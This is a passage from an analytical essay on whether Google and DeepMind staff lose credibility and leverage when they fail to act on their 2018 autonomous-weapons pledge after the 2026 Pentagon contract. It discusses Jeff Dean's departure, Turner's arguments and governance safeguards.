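| No action in a fight that looked hopeless | 0.43 | 0.50 |

With the original numbers, one failure to act halves the value of the next pledge. A second failure would lower the chance of action to 0.21, close to the 0.2 that the observer expects from staff who aren't firm. Further pledges would then add almost nothing, which is roughly what Turner means by a commitment that is eventually worthless.

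A stand is strong evidence that staff are firm only if they have to risk or give up something to take it. If firm staff would sign a petition with probability 0.95 and other staff with probability 0.6, a signature raises the estimated probability that the signer is firm only from 0.50 to 0.61.

A lost stand can still reduce staff's leverage, because managers also learn how much harm staff can do. Suppose management first thought a stand would cost the company $200 million and had a 55% chance of happening, for an expected cost of $110 million. If staff do nothing when the company crosses the red line, that expected cost falls to about $56 million.

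If staff take a stand and lose, management thinks they are more likely to act again, but it has also seen how little happened. Suppose management now estimates the cost of a stand at $80 million. The threat of another stand is then worth about $62 million, only slightly more than if staff had done nothing. If the estimate fell below about $72 million, staff would have kept more leverage by staying quiet. To end up with more leverage than they started with, they would need the estimate to stay above about $142 million.

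So Turner could be right about credibility and still be wrong that fighting a losing battle protects future influence. Whether it does depends on whether managers are more surprised by their staff's courage or by how little the stand hurt the company.

### What the Pentagon remembered

The best evidence that a company's conduct affects later expectations comes from a dispute that staff won. In March 2026 some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Project Maven in 2018, even though it had since bid for another military cloud contract, deleted its pledge on weapons and fired employees who protested against its work for Israel. The Maven revolt had also made Google wary of defence projects, according to Fortune.

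This fits the part of the example in which a stand raises expectations, and it suggests the effect can last for years. But the officials were judging a company, and they probably didn't know how many of the 2018 organisers still worked there. Staff in 2026 therefore inherited some credibility from people who had left, and they may pass on less now that Google has signed despite their objections.

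The episode doesn't test Turner's main claim, which is about the opposite case. There is no public example of an official or a manager dismissing a pledge because the person who made it had failed to act on an earlier one.

Anthropic's refusal in February 2026 shows how a reputation for firmness can backfire. The Pentagon had good reason to believe that the company would keep to its red lines, so it made itself less dependent on Anthropic. Officials said they would "never again" rely on a single AI provider. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, described new agreements with eight companies, including Google and OpenAI, as a "counterstatement" to the dispute. The Pentagon couldn't change the probability that Anthropic would refuse, but with eight suppliers, a refusal by any one of them does much less harm.

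### What the 2018 pledge promised

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, organised the autonomous-weapons pledge. Its signers agreed that people should never delegate the decision to kill to a machine, and that weapons that select and attack targets "without human intervention" would be dangerously destabilising. They called on governments to pass laws against such weapons. Because those laws didn't exist, they promised not to take part in making, selling or using lethal autonomous weapons, and not to "support" anyone else who did.

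DeepMind signed as an organisation. Demis Hassabis, his co-founder Shane Legg, the research executives Raia Hadsell and Jay Yagnik, and Jeff Dean also signed. Dean repeated the commitment on social media before Google signed the Pentagon contract.

The pledge doesn't mention resigning or say what signers should do about an employer. Turner bases a duty to leave on the pledge's word "support". The signers were building Gemini, Google was selling Gemini to the Pentagon for any lawful purpose, and the Pentagon wanted autonomous weapons. Turner notes that in 2026 the Pentagon requested more money for them than for the Marine Corps. He accepts that failing to forbid a use is different from helping with it, but answers that "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility".

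A signer could reply that a general-purpose model isn't a weapon. If "support" covers any tool that an army might build into a weapon, it also covers most computer chips and much published research, and almost nobody in the field could have signed honestly. Google's contract also says that its system "should not be used for" autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. That overlaps with the pledge, which concerned weapons with no human intervention.

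The reply works better for a model sold to everyone than for this contract. Google knew who the customer was and what it wanted, and had agreed to adjust its safety filters on request. Turner's reading of the pledge is therefore reasonable, but so is a narrower one. A signer who sincerely held the narrower reading wouldn't have thought the contract crossed a red line, so their inaction is weaker evidence that they aren't firm, as it would be if the fight were hopeless.

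Signers could have cleared this up with little effort. Turner, who writes online as turntrout, thinks they had three honest options: explain how staying fits the pledge, renounce the pledge, or quit. An explanation would have protected their reputation for keeping promises, but it would also have made people check their next promise for what it leaves out.

Turner also criticises signers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a statement from September 2025 that gave lethal autonomous weapons as an example of what to prohibit. In Transformer, he writes that prominent figures such as Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton stayed publicly silent when supporting red lines meant opposing the US government. This charge is weaker, because the signers had called for an agreement between governments and hadn't promised to intervene in every dispute. Bengio's office told Turner that Bengio wouldn't make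 a statement, and Turner doesn't report reaching Hinton.

The ethics association that Stuart Russell helped lead is a better example, because it promised its members a poll and never held one. Its interim director had invited people at the conference to join so that they could vote. Turner paid the $75 membership fee and later got his money back. If the association announces another poll, he and others who were in the room will have good reason to wait before paying.

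### Jeff Dean leaves Google

Dean left on 5 August 2026. Turner then added a note to his essay saying that Dean had now honoured the pledge, though he acknowledged that no public information connected the departure with the Pentagon.

The published reasons for leaving are different. In the messages released as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, by Pichai and Hassabis, Pichai told staff that Dean "wants to try something new". Dean was leaving with colleagues, including fellow senior Google engineer Sanjay Ghemawat, to start Discovery Loop, which aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. According to Fortune (2026), the company is a public benefit corporation, which means it has a stated public purpose as well as a duty to its shareholders. Turner quotes a press report that the founders wanted the fun and freedom of a start-up.

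Dean no longer develops Gemini, so his position now fits even Turner's strict reading of the pledge. But keeping a promise for unrelated reasons doesn't show that someone would keep it under pressure. Dean also still has ties to Google, which is a founding investor in the new company and will work with it on cloud computing.

Many other people were leaving too. In one week in June, Google lost Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Employees told Nolan that people were leaving because rivals were poaching them, because Google had fallen behind, and because they wanted shares in companies about to go public. Suppose firm researchers had a 50% chance of leaving that summer and the others had a 40% chance. An observer who initially thought a researcher had a 50% chance of being firm would raise that estimate to only about 56% after an unexplained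 departure. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) mentions employees who publicly said they had resigned over the contract, which gave observers much stronger evidence.

Pichai, whose decisions matter most, may know more than the public does about Dean's reasons for leaving. He tried to persuade Dean to stay, and Dean may have told him that the contract was one reason.

The same problem affects any judgment about what happened before Google signed. Turner heard that one senior person, whom he doesn't name, was working hard to stop the deal. Outsiders couldn't tell that person from a colleague who did nothing. Premise two is therefore most reliable for public actions, and it may fail for senior people, who do most of their arguing in private.

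Turner calls Dean a "tough case" and respects him for being the only Google executive to act publicly. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, defends Dean more strongly in *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*. He thinks Dean didn't use all his leverage but did more than almost anyone else, and he doesn't want readers to focus their blame on Dean when others did nothing.

Using Turner's argument as a rule for assigning blame could discourage executives from making commitments. Dean attracted attention because he had signed a pledge, repeated it and backed Anthropic in court. Critics would have no broken promise to quote from an equally powerful executive who had never said anything about weapons. If people who sign and fall short get more criticism than people who never sign, careful executives will learn to avoid making commitments, which would leave staff with even fewer promises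 to hold anyone to.

### Whether others discounted the next commitment

In summer 2026, after Google had signed, Hassabis published an essay calling for a standards body within the US government to test the most advanced AI models. Companies would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Reactions to the essay could show whether observers trusted him less.

Mowshowitz collected some of the reactions to the proposal. Jack Clark of Anthropic welcomed it. Nate Soares, who wants a much stronger response to the danger, complained that Hassabis had no plan for what to do if tests found a model dangerous. Others objected that the scheme might not cover models a company used only internally. In the comments Mowshowitz quotes on the proposal, people argued about its content, and nobody mentioned the Pentagon contract.

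Mowshowitz praised the essay but warned that calls for others to act, with no consequences attached, risk becoming "cheap talk", an economist's term for statements a speaker can make without giving anything up. He also expects the contract to make it harder for DeepMind to recruit and keep good people.

One writer chose this small sample of reactions, and the proposal was mostly a request to government. Listeners can judge a proposed law on its merits even if they distrust the person proposing it. Trust in Hassabis matters more for the voluntary stage, when companies could stop submitting models. The reactions therefore suggest that the third premise applies mainly to promises that depend on the speaker's own future conduct, but they don't refute it.

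### Reasons to stay

Hassabis generally defends staying by arguing that executives who take part in decisions can influence them. Mowshowitz accepts part of this. He writes that he would have accepted Pichai overruling Hassabis, although it would have shown that Hassabis's strategy of steering Google was failing. But he rejects Hassabis's claim that DeepMind's principles haven't changed.

That suggests a correction to the second premise. Someone who stays and admits to having lost gives observers less reason for distrust than someone who stays and denies there was anything to lose. But an executive who publicly describes being overruled on weapons may not be invited to the next discussion, so it is hard to keep this kind of influence while being honest enough for outsiders to check it.

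Some readers of Turner's essay thought he had naively overestimated the power of the executives he targeted. The government could pressure Google in ways the public might never see, and an executive can't decide alone what the parent company will sign. If these readers are right, the fight was closer to the hopeless case in the example, and we can infer little about the executives from their inaction.

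Turner replies that Google could still have walked away. Anthropic had refused the same demand two months earlier, so refusal was possible. But Dario Amodei ran Anthropic, while Dean and Hassabis would have had to persuade Pichai, and they had seen the government punish Anthropic for refusing. The chance that a firm person in their position would have taken a public stand was probably between 0.4 and 0.9, so people can reasonably disagree a good deal about what their silence means.

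Another defence is that influential people should save their political capital for a fight that matters more. Turner replies that this might explain avoiding a risky public statement, but not refusing private help. He had asked Russell's association for introductions to decision-makers at Google and received no reply. Someone who makes an introduction stakes some of their reputation on the request, but risks far less than they would in a public fight with the president.

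The bigger difficulty is that outsiders can't tell someone who is saving their influence for a later dispute from someone who never intends to use it. A person can defend holding back this way once or twice, but after that observers will reasonably want to see them use that influence.

Resigning hurts the people who remain, as Hirschman pointed out. It can make the individual more credible and the group less so. Suppose that 20 of a laboratory's 100 researchers are firm, and all 20 resign over a contract. Each has shown that they keep their word, but management now employs 80 people who won't act, and would be right to take their next petition less seriously. Turner's argument covers only what counterparties learn from the signers who stay, not what the company learns from losing everyone who would have fought.

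Finally, a lost campaign can lead to another. Nolan traces the union drive in DeepMind's London office to February 2025, when Google removed the weapons and surveillance exclusions from its AI Principles. The Pentagon contract was the final trigger. Google's internal message boards had reportedly been quiet in February 2025, and an observer using the numbers in the example would have almost stopped expecting the staff to act. Fifteen months later, some of them asked for union recognition and were discussing research strikes.

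The organisers may have needed time to find a form of protest that didn't require each person to resign alone, and hadn't necessarily become braver. The union drive has yet to win anything on military work. Many DeepMind employees barely noticed the Pentagon contract, so the drive is more an example of organisers recovering from a defeat than of a whole workforce doing so.

### "Trust is not Governance"

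Kirsch's essay "Trust is not Governance" includes a short history of DeepMind's safeguards, which Mowshowitz quotes. The first was an independent ethics board, reportedly a condition of the sale to Google in 2014. The board met once, informally, in 2015 and then effectively lapsed. The exclusions in the AI Principles came next, and Google had dropped those too by the time it signed the Pentagon contract.

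Kirsch concludes that Hassabis chose "trust instead of governance" and that the contract was the "litmus test" of that choice. Turner cites the essay as independent support for his view that Hassabis's participation in decision-making has achieved too little.

But Kirsch's history also makes Turner's argument about personal credibility less important. Google could drop each of these safeguards because nobody outside the company could enforce them. If a regulator or a court could have held Google to the 2018 exclusions, the Pentagon wouldn't have needed to guess whether Google's staff would stand firm, and Dean's willingness to resign would have mattered much less. Turner himself concludes that society can't rely on people with strong ethical views to stand firm.

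Staff still need some credibility to get enforceable rules, because a company rarely gives up control without a reason. But they would need it less often than if they had to threaten to leave over every contract.

Turner designed his proposed review body to need as little trust as possible, but it still relied on one person, the chief scientist, to appoint its seven members. If Google had adopted the plan that spring, Dean would presumably have chosen them a few months before he left the company. His powers over the body would then have passed to a successor, perhaps Hassabis, who became Alphabet's chief scientist in the same reshuffle.
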